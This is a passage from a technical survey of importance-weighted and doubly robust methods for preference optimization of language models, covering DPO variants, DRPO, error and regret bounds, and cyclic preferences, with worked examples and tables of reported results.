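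They built the extra models by giving the original model contrasting instructions, by fine-tuning it separately on preferred and rejected responses, or by running DPO with the normal and the reversed labels. They then trained Llama 2 7B on a safety dataset and used an automatic classifier to judge its answers. The classifier rated 74.4% of answers safe after ordinary DPO, and 75.9%, 89.6% and 96.7% with token weights from the prompted, fine-tuned and DPO-trained models, respectively. The estimated token rewards clearly matter, because setting every weight to 1 gave 74.9% and random weights gave only 21%.

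These gains provide little evidence about correcting for a change of policy. Liu and colleagues think the contrasting instructions worked poorly because the recorded responses differed from the model's own output. When the model generated the training responses itself, 68.3% of this version's answers were safe, compared with 49.8% for DPO. The method therefore seems to work less well under the mismatch that the other two methods try to correct.

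| | WPO | IS-DPO | TIS-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Current policy | Current policy | Idealized dataset |
| Denominator | None, or an average taken from the same policy | Reference policy | Recorded dataset |
| Level | Whole pair | Whole pair | Single token, with the ratio inverted in the loss |
| Variance control | Geometric mean over tokens | Cap on the pair weight | Limits on the estimated token reward |
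| Distribution targeted | Recorded pairs, shifted toward text the policy finds predictable | Pairs from the current policy, if the reference policy wrote the data and the cap rarely applies | Data with equal expected rewards for all tokens |

### Reweighting old pairs or collecting new ones

Reweighting requires no new comparisons, but in Zhou and colleagues' experiments new data helped much more than reweighting. For each prompt, they sampled five responses from the starting model and one from GPT-4 Turbo, which also labeled them. Ordinary DPO on these new pairs reached AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 37.9% for Mistral and 44.2% for Llama 3, compared with 24.4% and 33.8% for WPO on the old pairs. WPO on the new pairs reached 42.0% and 45.8%.

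Some of the advantage probably comes from GPT-4 Turbo, which supplied responses for the new data and was also the opponent on the benchmark. Without GPT-4 Turbo's responses, WPO worked better for Llama 3 on the model's own responses than on the old pairs, but slightly worse for Mistral. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the lower quality of Mistral's initial responses. They also acknowledge that WPO does not fully close the gap with training on fresh data.

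A developer can also generate new responses and score them with a reward model trained on the old pairs, which requires no new labels. In Ackermann and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning with such a reward model, without OCRM, beat WPO in four of six settings. WPO won the other two, by 17 points over PPO for Pythia 2.8B and by 7 points over GRPO for Pythia 6.9B. DPO and WPO did better than the methods that generated new responses when there was little preference data, but worse when there was more.

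A small amount of new data may be enough. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% of data with rejected responses from the model itself, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. Using 20% gave 39.2%. With lower-quality preferred responses, 10% raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%. But with the higher-quality preferred responses, the score on a truthfulness test fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

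Adding new pairs sampled from the current policy would also bound the exact weights, because that policy would become part of the mixture in the denominator. The bound would loosen as the policy changed, but a developer could tighten it again by collecting another small batch.

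## A doubly robust estimate of how often a policy is preferred

Unlike a doubly robust estimate, the weighted versions of reward modeling and DPO have no second model to make up for errors in their weights. The first doubly robust method for language models used texts that people had rated one at a time, and later ones used comparisons.

### Texts that carry a numerical outcome

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) uses records that each contain one text and one number, such as a star rating or a count of upvotes. The goal is a language model whose texts cause high ratings, which is harder than imitating texts that happen to have them. Readers usually choose what they read, and their reasons for choosing can also affect their ratings. For example, people who use hate speech are more likely both to read hateful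 posts and to rate them highly. Crowdsourcing platforms avoid this problem by assigning texts to readers at random.

Let $\mu(y)$ be the probability of assigning text $y$, $r_i$ the rating of the assigned text $y_i$, and $\hat r$ a model that predicts ratings. Causal preference optimization (CPO) trains $\pi$ to maximize the weighted average of $r_i$, with weights $\pi(y_i)/\mu(y_i)$. The doubly robust form, DR-CPO, maximizes

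$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\mu(y_i)}\big(r_i-\hat r(y_i)\big)+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\frac{\pi(\tilde y_j)}{\pi_0(\tilde y_j)}\,\hat r(\tilde y_j).$$

The first sum is the usual weighted residual. The second replaces the direct method, which would need new texts from $\pi$ after every update. Lin and colleagues instead generate the texts $\tilde y_j$ once, from a fixed model $\pi_0$, and reweight them as $\pi$ changes. This reduces the computation needed for training but adds a second set of weights, which can become as extreme as the first.

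The objective is unbiased if either $\mu$ or $\hat r$ is correct. Lin and colleagues argue that $\mu$ is always correct because the experimenters chose the assignment probabilities. However, if each reader gets one of $n$ texts at random, $\mu$ is $1/n$ for those texts and zero for every other text. A language model can write other texts, so overlap fails. In their experiments, they replaced $1/n$ with the probability under a copy of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on the texts. This gives other texts positive probability, but it makes $\mu$ an estimate, so the objective is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

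DR-CPO should have lower variance than CPO when $m$ is much larger than $n$ and $\hat r$ predicts the ratings reasonably well. The experiments included one dataset where prediction was easy and one where it was hard. The easy one contained social media comments that annotators had marked as hateful or not. GPT-4 compared the trained models' texts on 2,000 prompts, and DR-CPO significantly outperformed both plain fine-tuning and training on the outcome model alone. Its lead over CPO was not quite significant.

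In the hard dataset, readers of short texts about the Hong Kong protests had rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the United States should support Hong Kong. CPO did better than DR-CPO on this dataset, and training on the outcome model alone did worse than fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues suggest that a poor outcome model may add noise instead of removing bias.

Lin and colleagues also tested robustness by training the outcome model on Hong Kong ratings with the sign reversed. Training on that model alone gave significantly worse texts, while DR-CPO's texts got somewhat better, which they do not explain. The result supports the claim about bias but not the one about variance. If $\hat r$ is exactly the negative of the true average rating, the residual is on average twice that rating, and its contribution to the variance is four times as large as in CPO.

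The judgments were noisy. On 200 Hong Kong examples, agreement between human annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.170, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between people and GPT-4 was 0.219, so GPT-4 was about as good a judge as another person.

### From ratings to comparisons

Lin and colleagues left paired data to future work. A few months later, *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gave a doubly robust estimator for lists of responses that people had ranked. With two responses per list, a policy generates a first response and then a different second one, and its value is the chance that people prefer the first. This measures how well the policy's own ranking matches people's, so it can differ from the total preference. In the running example, $\pi$ has a value of 0.503 by this measure and a total preference of 0.527.

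Bhargava and colleagues reduce the variance by weighting each set of responses as a whole, ignoring the order in which the policy generated them, because that order doesn't affect how people rank them. In simulations with seven possible responses per query and a correct reward model, the doubly robust estimator with these weights had the lowest error. Applying it to text requires a shortlist of responses. They suggest using the most frequent responses to each query and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1, which leaves out everything else the model might write.

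Xu and colleagues estimate the total preference itself, without a shortlist. They assume that both responses in a pair, $Y^{(1)}$ and $Y^{(2)}$, are independent draws from $\mu$. The label $Z$ is 1 if people prefer the first and 0 if they prefer the second.

**The direct method.** The total preference compares a response from $\pi$ with one from $\mu$, and every record already contains two responses from $\mu$. Either can be the opponent, so

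$$p^*(\pi)=\frac12\sum_{a=1}^2\mathbb E\Big[\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid X)}\,g^*\big(X,y,Y^{(a)}\big)\Big].$$

The direct method replaces $g^*$ with a fitted preference model $\hat g$. The developer generates new responses from $\pi$, uses $\hat g$ to compare each one with the two recorded responses, and averages the results. This doesn't require knowing $\mu(y\mid x)$, because the recorded responses were sampled from $\mu$. But the method uses the labels at most to fit $\hat g$, so any error in $\hat g$ remains in the estimate.

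**Importance sampling.** For a given pair, the average of $Z$ is $g^*(X,Y^{(1)},Y^{(2)})$. Multiplying by $w(X,Y^{(1)})$ changes the distribution of the first response from $\mu$ to $\pi$ and leaves the second as it was, which is exactly the comparison in the total preference. The same argument works with the responses swapped and the label $1-Z$. Averaging the two versions gives

$$p^*(\pi)=\frac12\,\mathbb E\Big[w(X,Y^{(1)})\,Z+w(X,Y^{(2)})\,(1-Z)\Big].$$

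One of the two terms is always zero, so the estimate is half the average weight of the preferred responses. With the running example's shares of preferred responses, it equals $\tfrac12(0.500\times0.4+0.264\times1+0.236\times2.5)=0.527$.

The formula uses a weight for only one response at a time, because the opponent is still drawn from $\mu$. Correcting a reward model requires the product of two weights, which has a far larger variance. Total preference is therefore much easier to estimate than the reward-model loss, though still hard to estimate for long texts.

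**The combination.** Let $\hat w=\pi/\hat\mu$ be the weight with an estimated denominator. The doubly robust estimate averages the following over all records:

$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^2\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid X)}\,\hat g\big(X,y,Y^{(a)}\big)+\frac12\Big[\hat w(X,Y^{(1)})-\hat w(X,Y^{(2)})\Big]\Big[Z-\hat g\big(X,Y^{(1)},Y^{(2)}\big)\Big].$$

The first part is the direct method, and the second corrects it using the residual $Z-\hat g$. The minus sign between the weights comes from using each pair in both orders. Swapping the responses changes the label to $1-Z$ and the prediction to $1-\hat g$, which flips the sign of the residual.

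Using both orders reduces the variance by more than half without adding labels. In the running example, with $\mu$ and $g^*$ both correct, the variance per pair is 0.330 with one order and 0.057 with both. A label that favors the first response by chance raises one version of the estimate and lowers the other, and these effects cancel completely when the two responses have equal weights. Comparing a response with its own copy therefore adds no noise to the correction, even though the label is a coin flip.

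The swap is valid only if $\hat g(x,y,y')+\hat g(x,y',y)=1$. A Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this, but a language model used as a judge may favor whichever response comes first. If its outputs for the two orders add up to 1.1 on average, the estimate is too high by 0.05 even when $\mu$ is exactly right. The developer can prevent this by averaging $\hat g(x,y,y')$ with $1-\hat g(x,y',y)$.

For the same reason, setting $\hat g$ to zero does not reduce the formula to importance sampling, although Xu and colleagues write that it does. A preference model that always outputs zero is inconsistent when the two responses are swapped, and this makes the estimate too low by 0.5. In the running example, the estimate is 0.027.

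### The running example in expectation

The table shows what each method converges to in the running example with unlimited data. The poor preference model gives every comparison a probability of 0.5, and the poor estimate of $\mu$ gives A, B and C a probability of one third each.

| Preference model $\hat g$ | Estimate $\hat\mu$ | Direct method | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
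| Always 0.5 | Correct | 0.500 | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| Always 0.5 | Uniform | 0.500 | 0.446 | 0.511 |
| Correct | Uniform | 0.527 | 0.446 | 0.527 |
| Correct | Correct | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.527 |

The correction in the first row comes from B and C. Their chances of beating a draw from $\mu$ are 0.44 and 0.59, so their average residuals are −0.06 and 0.09. Since $\pi$ generates them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5, the correction is $0.3\times(-0.06)+0.5\times0.09=0.027$. With a uniform $\hat\mu$, the weights of B and C are 0.9 and 1.5 instead of 1 and 2.5. Their true probabilities under $\mu$ are 0.3 and 0.2, so the correction falls to $0.3\times0.9\times(-0.06)+0.2\times1.5\times0.09=0.011$.

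When $\hat g$ is correct, the residual averages to zero for every pair, so the weights introduce no bias for any $\hat\mu$ that keeps them finite.

In general, let $q(x,y)$ be the true chance that $y$ beats a draw from $\mu$, and let $\hat q(x,y)$ be the average of $\hat g(x,y,y')$ over the same opponents. The bias is

$$\mathbb E_x\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\left(1-\frac{\mu(y\mid x)}{\hat\mu(y\mid x)}\right)\big(\hat q(x,y)-q(x,y)\big).$$

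This is the same product of errors as in bandits, with the win rate against $\mu$ in place of the reward. Errors on individual pairs can cancel within a win rate. In the second row, predicting 0.5 is wrong for both A against B (true value 0.7) and A against C (true value 0.2), but response A adds nothing to the bias because its overall win rate is 0.5.

The same cancellation occurs with a Bradley–Terry model. The version fitted earlier to pairs from $\mu$ reverses the comparison between B and C, but it reproduces each response's win rate against $\mu$, so the direct method with this model gives exactly the correct total preference, 0.527. The model can reproduce these win rates because each of the three responses has its own freely adjustable reward and the data are unlimited. A neural network shares its parameters among all responses and has few labels for each, so its win rates can be wrong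 too.

### The error bound and the efficiency claim

For a finite dataset, let $\delta_g$ be the root mean squared error of $\hat g$ and $\delta_\mu$ that of the ratio $\hat\mu/\mu$, which should equal 1. Both are averages over responses from $\mu$. Xu and colleagues prove that with $n$ pairs, the mean squared error of the doubly robust estimate is

$$\frac{V}{n}+O\!\left(\frac{\delta_g}{n}\right)+O\!\left(\frac{\delta_\mu}{n}\right)+O\big(\delta_\mu^2\,\delta_g^2\big),$$

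where $V$ is the variance of one record's contribution when both models are correct. The notation $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant times". The first three terms shrink as the dataset grows. The last is the squared bias, and it stays the same size however many pairs people label, unless the models also improve. It disappears if either model is exactly right, which is the double robustness property. If both errors are 0.1, the last term is 0.0001 times its constant, so the bias is at most 0.01 times the square root of that constant.

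The theorem assumes that $\pi/\mu$ and $\pi/\hat\mu$ never exceed a fixed limit $W$. The main statement absorbs $W$ into the constants, but the proof shows how they depend on it. The first term can grow in proportion to $W$, the next two in proportion to $W^{3/2}$, and the last in proportion to $W^2$. In the running example, $W$ is 2.5. With $W=100$ and both errors at 0.1, the bound on the bias is of order 1, which is uninformative for a probability. Because $W$ must also bound the estimated ratio, a fitted model that gives some recorded responses far too little probability can make the bound useless even when the true policies are close.

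In *best-of-N* sampling, for example, the true ratio is bounded by construction. A developer generates $N$ responses from the original model and keeps the one with the highest score. If no single response is very likely, a response that outscores a fraction $F$ of the original model's responses has an importance weight of about $NF^{N-1}$, which can't exceed $N$. With $N=4$, a response that outscores 90% of the original model's responses has a weight of about 2.9, regardless of its length.

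Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, use this to build a doubly robust estimator for numerical rewards that needs no response probabilities. They estimate $F$ by generating more responses to the same prompt and counting how many have lower scores. The method therefore works with closed models that return only text. It requires the target policy to be a known selection rule applied to $\mu$, so it does not apply to a policy with newly trained parameters.

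The leading term $V/n$ is the *semiparametric efficiency bound*, the smallest large-sample error that any estimator in a broad class can achieve without assuming a particular form for $g^*$ or $\mu$. Xu and colleagues prove that their estimator reaches this bound if $\delta_g$ and $\delta_\mu$ both go to zero and their product shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. Both conditions hold if $\delta_g$ and $\delta_\mu$ each shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, a much slower rate than the estimate itself achieves. This is useful because large models fitted to limited data often learn slowly.

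The next table compares variances in the running example with the correct $\mu$. Dividing each variance by the number of pairs gives the variance of the estimate.

| Estimator | Variance per pair |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.177 |
| Doubly robust, $\hat g$ always 0.5 | 0.078 |
| Doubly robust, $\hat g$ correct | 0.057 |

An uninformative preference model, with $\hat g=0.5$ for every pair, still provides most of the improvement. Importance sampling assigns each pair half the winner's weight, so its values vary widely even when the two responses are equally likely to win. With $\hat g=0.5$, the doubly robust value is one half plus a quarter of the difference between the winner's weight and the loser's, so pairs with similar weights contribute values close to 0.5.

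The efficiency bound applies to analysts who have to learn the true preference function $g^*$ from the data. An analyst who already knew $g^*$ would do better with the direct method alone, whose variance per pair is only 0.002 in this example, because the correction would add label noise without removing any bias. The correction protects against a preference model that might be wrong, but it increases the variance.

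### Tests on film reviews

To test the estimator against a known answer, Xu and colleagues built a task in which a classifier supplies the preferences. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on 25,000 IMDb film reviews and used it to complete reviews from their first five words. The classifier then estimated the probability that each completion was positive. They used the log-odds of that probability as the reward and sampled preference labels from a Bradley–Terry model based on differences in reward.

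The fine-tuned model was $\mu$, and they trained it further with DPO on the labeled pairs to get a target policy. They then generated one completion from each policy for each of 25,000 test prompts. Averaging the true preference probabilities gave a total preference of 0.681 for the target policy.

They tested all four combinations of correct and wrong $\hat g$ and $\hat\mu$. The correct $\hat g$ was the function that produced the labels, and the wrong one was a random number between 0 and 1. The correct $\hat\mu$ was the fine-tuned model, and the wrong one was the same model before fine-tuning. For the direct-method part, they drew eight responses per prompt from the target policy. They clipped the weights at 100 when $\hat\mu$ was correct and at 40 when it was wrong, so those cases differ in both the cap and the denominator of the weights.

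Over 500 simulations, the estimate's error fell substantially as the sample grew when either model was correct, and it was close to zero at 1,500 pairs when both were. When both models were wrong, the error was much larger than in the other cases and barely improved after 800 pairs.

The random $\hat g$ is only mildly wrong, because its outputs average 0.5 and are unrelated to the text, so its errors mostly add noise. A real preference model might consistently favor long or confident answers, and a policy trained to maximize its scores would produce more of them. With the correct $\mu$ and no clipping, the doubly robust estimate would remove that bias too, but this experiment doesn't test that. The experiment also doesn't include cyclic preferences, since the labels follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly.

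Xu and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. These are the mean squared errors:

| Pairs | Both correct | Wrong preference model | Wrong $\hat\mu$ | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0022 | 0.0249 | 0.0669 | 0.2652 |
| 1,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0188 | 0.0214 | 0.0693 |
| 2,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0168 | 0.0134 | 0.0433 |
| 3,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0166 | 0.0084 | 0.0460 |

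If an estimate is unbiased, its mean squared error should be inversely proportional to the number of pairs, so their product should be roughly constant. The product stays between 1.1 and 1.4 when both models are correct, and between 21 and 33 when only $\hat\mu$ is wrong. Both columns therefore match the theory, but the wrong weights make each pair about twenty times less informative. A correct preference model prevents bad weights from causing bias, but the weights still multiply the randomness in the labels.

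With only the preference model wrong, the product rises from 12 to 50. The error levels off near 0.0166, although by the theorem it should go to zero when $\hat\mu$ is correct. Noise from the random $\hat g$ can't be the cause, because it should keep shrinking as the number of pairs grows. If most of the remaining error is bias, the estimate is off by about 0.13, which is large for a quantity that was only 0.18 away from an even chance in the smaller model's test.

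Clipping is one possible cause. With the random preference model, the direct method's estimate averages 0.5, so the weighted residuals must correct the whole difference between 0.5 and the true value. Capping the weights at 100 removes part of that correction wherever the true weight is larger, and more data does not restore it. If the true value was again close to 0.681, a bias of 0.13 toward 0.5 would mean that the correction was less than a third of the size needed.

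Missing responses could produce the same pattern without any clipping. The sample may not yet contain the rare responses with the largest weights, as in Chatterjee and Diaconis's two-token example. The error would then eventually start falling again, perhaps only at sample sizes far beyond 3,000. A third possibility is that the researchers computed the responses' probabilities under different settings from those used to generate them, such as a different temperature, which would make the supposedly correct $\hat\mu$ slightly wrong.

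The published figures don't show which explanation is right, because they combine bias and variance in one number and each column uses a single cap. Repeating the test with several caps and reporting the average estimate and average weight for each would separate these causes. An average weight well below 1 before clipping would suggest missing responses or wrong probabilities, while a drop only after clipping would suggest that the cap is the cause.

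## Training with the doubly robust objective when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

Xu and colleagues also use their estimator for training. Their algorithm, doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), looks for the policy with the highest estimated total preference, less a KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\;\hat p_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi)-\beta\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\hat\mu(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

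The same fitted model $\hat\mu$ is the denominator of the weights and the anchor of the penalty.

### The algorithm

Before training, the developer fits $\hat g$ and $\hat\mu$ and freezes them. The developer also adds a copy of every pair with the responses in reverse order and the label flipped. Training then goes through these steps for each pair:

1. Sample $m$ new responses $y_1,\dots,y_m$ from the current policy. Xu and colleagues use three per prompt for summaries and two for dialogue.
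2. Use $\hat g$ to compare each new response with the recorded response $Y^{(2)}$, and compute $S=\frac1m\sum_j\hat g(X,y_j,Y^{(2)})\log\pi(y_j\mid X)$.
3. Compute the weight $\hat w=\pi(Y^{(1)}\mid X)/\hat\mu(Y^{(1)}\mid X)$ and clip it to the range from 0.04 to 2.5. Multiply it by the residual $Z-\hat g(X,Y^{(1)},Y^{(2)})$, detach the product from the gradient, and multiply that by $\log\pi(Y^{(1)}\mid X)$ to get $R$.
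4. With $\rho_j=\hat\mu(y_j\mid X)/\pi(y_j\mid X)$, estimate the KL penalty as $K=\frac1m\sum_j(\rho_j-1-\log\rho_j)$.
5. Take a gradient step that lowers $-\tfrac12(S+R)+\beta K$, with $\beta=0.04$.

The logarithms come from the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. On average, the gradient of $S$ equals that of the direct method, and the gradient of $R$ equals that of the weighted correction wherever clipping does not change the weight. The factor of ½ seems to be left over from a version that summed over both orders of each pair. When the dataset contains both orders, the factor halves the preference terms, which has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

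Suppose C beat A in one pair from the running example, and $\hat g$ had predicted a 59% chance of that outcome. The residual is 0.41 and C's weight is 2.5, so the step raises $\log\pi(C)$ with a coefficient of about 1.0. In the reversed copy, A comes first with a residual of −0.41 and a weight of 0.4, so the step lowers $\log\pi(A)$ with a coefficient of about 0.16.

Unless the clipped weight is detached from the gradient computation, its gradient is zero outside the clipping range, and pairs with weights out there drop out of training. Detaching the weight keeps them in, but the lower limit then matters more than it would in an estimate. When the policy has almost stopped generating a rejected response, the exact weight is close to zero, so training barely changes that response's probability. With a lower limit of 0.04, every pass reduces the probability further.

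The range includes all three weights in the running example, but it is narrow for text. With log-normal weights and a KL divergence of 5 nats, clipping raises 71% of the weights to 0.04 and lowers 3% to 2.5. The clipped weights average 0.20 instead of 1, so the correction gets about a fifth of the total weight it should. Xu and colleagues call the range "fairly casual" and say they chose it to limit variance. In their test of the estimator, they clipped at 100 or 40.

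The KL term also differs from the one in the objective. The training program treats the sampled responses as fixed when it differentiates $K$, so the average gradient is $-\mathbb E_{y\sim\hat\mu}[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid X)]$. This is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\mu\,\|\,\pi)$, which is the objective's divergence with the two policies exchanged. It is largest when $\pi$ assigns very low probability to responses that $\hat\mu$ often generates.

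### The regret bounds

*Regret* is the gap between the total preference of the best policy in the class and that of the trained policy. Let $v$ measure the complexity of the policy class and $n$ the number of pairs. Xu and colleagues prove, without assuming a Bradley–Terry model, that DRPO's regret is at most of order

$$\beta+\sqrt{\frac vn}+\frac vn+\delta_\mu\,\delta_g.$$

The errors of the two fitted models appear only as a product, as in the estimate. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, a reward $r^*$ exists, and the three methods can be compared by how much expected reward they lose. Here $\delta_r$ is the error of the fitted reward, and $c$ is the smallest gap, across all prompts, between the best and second-best responses.

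| Method | Bound on lost reward |
|---|---|
| DRPO | $\beta+\sqrt{v/n}+v/n+\delta_\mu\delta_r$ |
| PPO | $\beta+\sqrt{v/n}+v/n+\delta_r$ |
| DPO | $e^{-c/\beta}+\tfrac1\beta\sqrt{v/n}+\delta_\mu$ |

These formulas omit the largest allowed weight, $W$, which appears in the proofs. With $W$ included, DRPO's last term is $W\delta_\mu\delta_r$ and PPO's is $\sqrt W\,\delta_r$. Ignoring other constants, DRPO's term is smaller only if $\delta_\mu$ is below $1/\sqrt W$. For $W=100$, this requires a relative error below 10% in the estimated probabilities. DRPO's $\sqrt{v/n}$ term also grows in proportion to $W$, while PPO's does not.

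For text, $W$ would have to be enormous. The theorem assumes that the class contains the policy with the highest expected reward and that no policy in the class has a weight above $W$. That policy always gives the best response, so its weight on that response is $1/\mu(y\mid x)$. For a 100-token response with typical token probabilities of 0.6 under $\mu$, this is about $10^{22}$.

Whether a wrong reference policy reduces the reward DPO achieves depends on the policy class, even though DPO's bound suggests a loss in every case. DPO fits $\beta\log(\pi/\hat\mu)$ to the labels. If the class is unrestricted, some policy makes this expression equal to $r^*$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, whatever positive probabilities $\hat\mu$ assigns. DPO therefore recovers the true reward, and its policy is proportional to $\hat\mu\exp(r^*/\beta)$. The error in $\hat\mu$ affects this policy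 less as $\beta$ shrinks. In the running example with $\beta=0.1$, replacing the reference $\mu$ with a uniform one raises C's share from 94% to 97% and leaves the fitted rewards unchanged.

The $\delta_\mu$ term comes from DPO's realizability assumption, under which policies in the class can express $r^*$ relative to the *true* reference $\mu$. Replacing $\mu$ with $\hat\mu$ shifts every expressible reward by $\beta\log(\mu/\hat\mu)$, so a restricted class may no longer be able to express $r^*$. The reward error is then proportional to $\beta\delta_\mu$. Turning the reward into a policy divides this error by $\beta$, leaving a term proportional to $\delta_\mu$.

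For example, suppose people like A and B equally, and the policy class can change only C's probability while A and B stay in the ratio 5:3. With $\mu$ as the reference, every policy in the class gives A and B the same implicit reward, which is correct. With a uniform reference, A's implicit reward exceeds B's by $\beta\log(5/3)$ for every policy, so more data cannot remove the gap.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) treats the restricted class as the normal case. It shows that DPO then finds the expressible reward closest to the true one, where the distance depends on how often each pair appears. The resulting policy can reverse people's preferences or be worse than the starting policy, even with unlimited labels that follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly.

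### Cycles and limited reward models

A Bradley–Terry preference model can be wrong because no reward fits the preferences, or because a suitable reward exists and the model can't represent it. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, separate these two errors. Let $f^*(y,y')$ be the logarithm of the odds that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. If rewards explain the preferences, $f^*$ is a difference between two rewards, so it must add up to zero around any three responses. They call the sum the *curl*:

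$$f^*(y_1,y_2)+f^*(y_2,y_3)+f^*(y_3,y_1).$$

In the running example, the curl is $0.85+0.85+1.39=3.08$. The curl can also be nonzero when preferences don't form a cycle. If people preferred A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.7, the ranking would be consistent. The curl would still be 0.85, because a Bradley–Terry model would require A to beat C 84% of the time, not 70%.

The average squared curl over random triples is zero exactly when a Bradley–Terry model holds. Wills and colleagues bound DPO's lowest achievable excess loss by a term for the curl plus a term for the limits of the reward model. A larger network can make the reward-model term as small as desired but doesn't change the curl term. On pairs of different responses from $\mu$ in the running example, always picking the more popular response agrees with 73% of the labels, while no set of rewards can agree with more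 than 65%.

That loss concerns individual pairs, whereas total preference depends only on each response's average win rate. The Bradley–Terry model fitted to pairs from $\mu$ got those averages exactly right in the running example, despite the cycle. To see why, suppose each response has its own adjustable reward $r(y)$ and both responses in each pair are independent draws from $\mu$. For one prompt, the expected loss is

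$$\mathcal L(r)=-\sum_{y,y'}\mu(y)\mu(y')\,g^*(y,y')\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big).$$

A given response $y$ appears in this sum both as the first response and as the second. The derivative of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$, and swapping two responses changes $g^*$ to $1-g^*$ and $\sigma$ to $1-\sigma$. Collecting both kinds of term gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial r(y)}&=\mu(y)\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\Big[-g^*(1-\sigma)+(1-g^*)\,\sigma\Big]\\
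&=\mu(y)\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)-g^*(y,y')\Big].
\end{aligned}$$

At the minimum, this derivative is zero for every response, so each response's predicted win rate against $\mu$ equals its true win rate. Averaging these win rates over responses from $\pi$ gives the correct total preference for any $\pi$ that $\mu$ covers, so the direct method is exact without the doubly robust correction.

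A neural network has fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so its best fit satisfies a weaker condition. With $\hat q$ and $q$ for the predicted and true win rates against $\mu$,

$$\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\mu}\Big[\big(\hat q(x,y)-q(x,y)\big)\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\Big]=0.$$

The bias of the direct method is $\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\mu}[w(\hat q-q)]$. It disappears if the weight $w$ is a fixed linear combination of the components of $\nabla_\phi r_\phi$. Otherwise, the fit leaves errors that bias the estimate for the new policy, and the correction is useful. The table gives the estimates for three Bradley–Terry models, each fitted to unlimited data. The true value is 0.527.

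| Preference model | Direct method | Doubly robust, correct $\mu$ | Doubly robust, uniform $\hat\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each response, fitted to pairs from $\mu$ | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| Same reward for A and C, fitted to pairs from $\mu$ | 0.500 | 0.527 | 0.512 |
| Separate rewards, fitted to data with 10% A, 80% B and 10% C | 0.425 | 0.527 | 0.468 |

The second model gives A and C the same score, perhaps because it responds only to some feature they share. Since $\mu$ and $\pi$ differ only in how often they generate A and C, this model shows no improvement. The third was trained mostly on comparisons with B, which A usually wins and C usually loses, so it ranks C last and scores the better policy below the other. A developer who uses a reward model trained on someone else's comparisons can run into the same problem.

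Overfitting $\hat g$ can nearly eliminate the correction. If $\hat g$ has memorized the labels, it predicts close to 1 for every recorded winner and close to 0 for every loser, so the residuals on those pairs are almost zero. The doubly robust estimate is then nearly the same as the direct method's, whatever $\hat g$ predicts for new text. Computing the residuals on pairs that were not used to fit $\hat g$ avoids this.

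### What maximizing total preference means in a cycle

Even an exact estimate of total preference can lead to a questionable policy, because total preference only measures how well a policy does against $\mu$. Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes it always answers C, which has the highest win rate against $\mu$ (0.59). But a policy that always answers B would beat that policy 70% of the time, even though B has the lowest win rate against $\mu$ (0.44).

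A KL penalty reduces the conflict but does not remove it. With $\beta=0.04$ and $\mu$ as the anchor, the policy that exactly maximizes the DRPO objective generates C 77% of the time, A 20% and B 3%. A policy that always answers B beats it 61% of the time.

The result also depends on which model supplied the data. If the recorded responses had come from $\pi$, B would have the highest win rate and training would favor B instead. This can't happen when a Bradley–Terry model holds, because the response with the highest reward then has the highest win rate against every opponent.

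Group preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose three people rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

*General preference models* take both responses as input and predict the winner without assigning rewards, so they can represent the running example's probabilities exactly. Xu and colleagues use such a model as $\hat g$ in one version of DRPO. This can make $\hat g$ more accurate, but even an exact $\hat g$ leads to C, because the objective is the same.

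*Nash learning from human feedback* changes the objective by treating alignment as a game between two policies and looking for a policy that no other beats more than half the time. In the running example, that policy generates A, B and C with probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. Every response wins half of its comparisons against this policy, so the policy's total preference over $\mu$ is 0.500, compared with 0.59 for always answering C. A developer has to choose between beating the old model as often as possible and not losing to any alternative more than half the time.

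Xu and colleagues suggest extending their estimator to Nash learning, which would require comparing arbitrary policies. If the opponent were not $\mu$, each recorded pair would have to be weighted by the product of two importance weights, as in reward-model correction.

### Summaries and dialogue

Xu and colleagues tested DRPO on the Reddit summarization comparisons and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. For summarization, they initialized the policies from a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and also used that model as $\hat\mu$. Its developers had fine-tuned it on human-written summaries from a different dataset, so it was probably a poor estimate of the mixture that produced the recorded responses. For dialogue, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on both the preferred and the rejected responses, which is the right way to fit a substitute for $\mu$.

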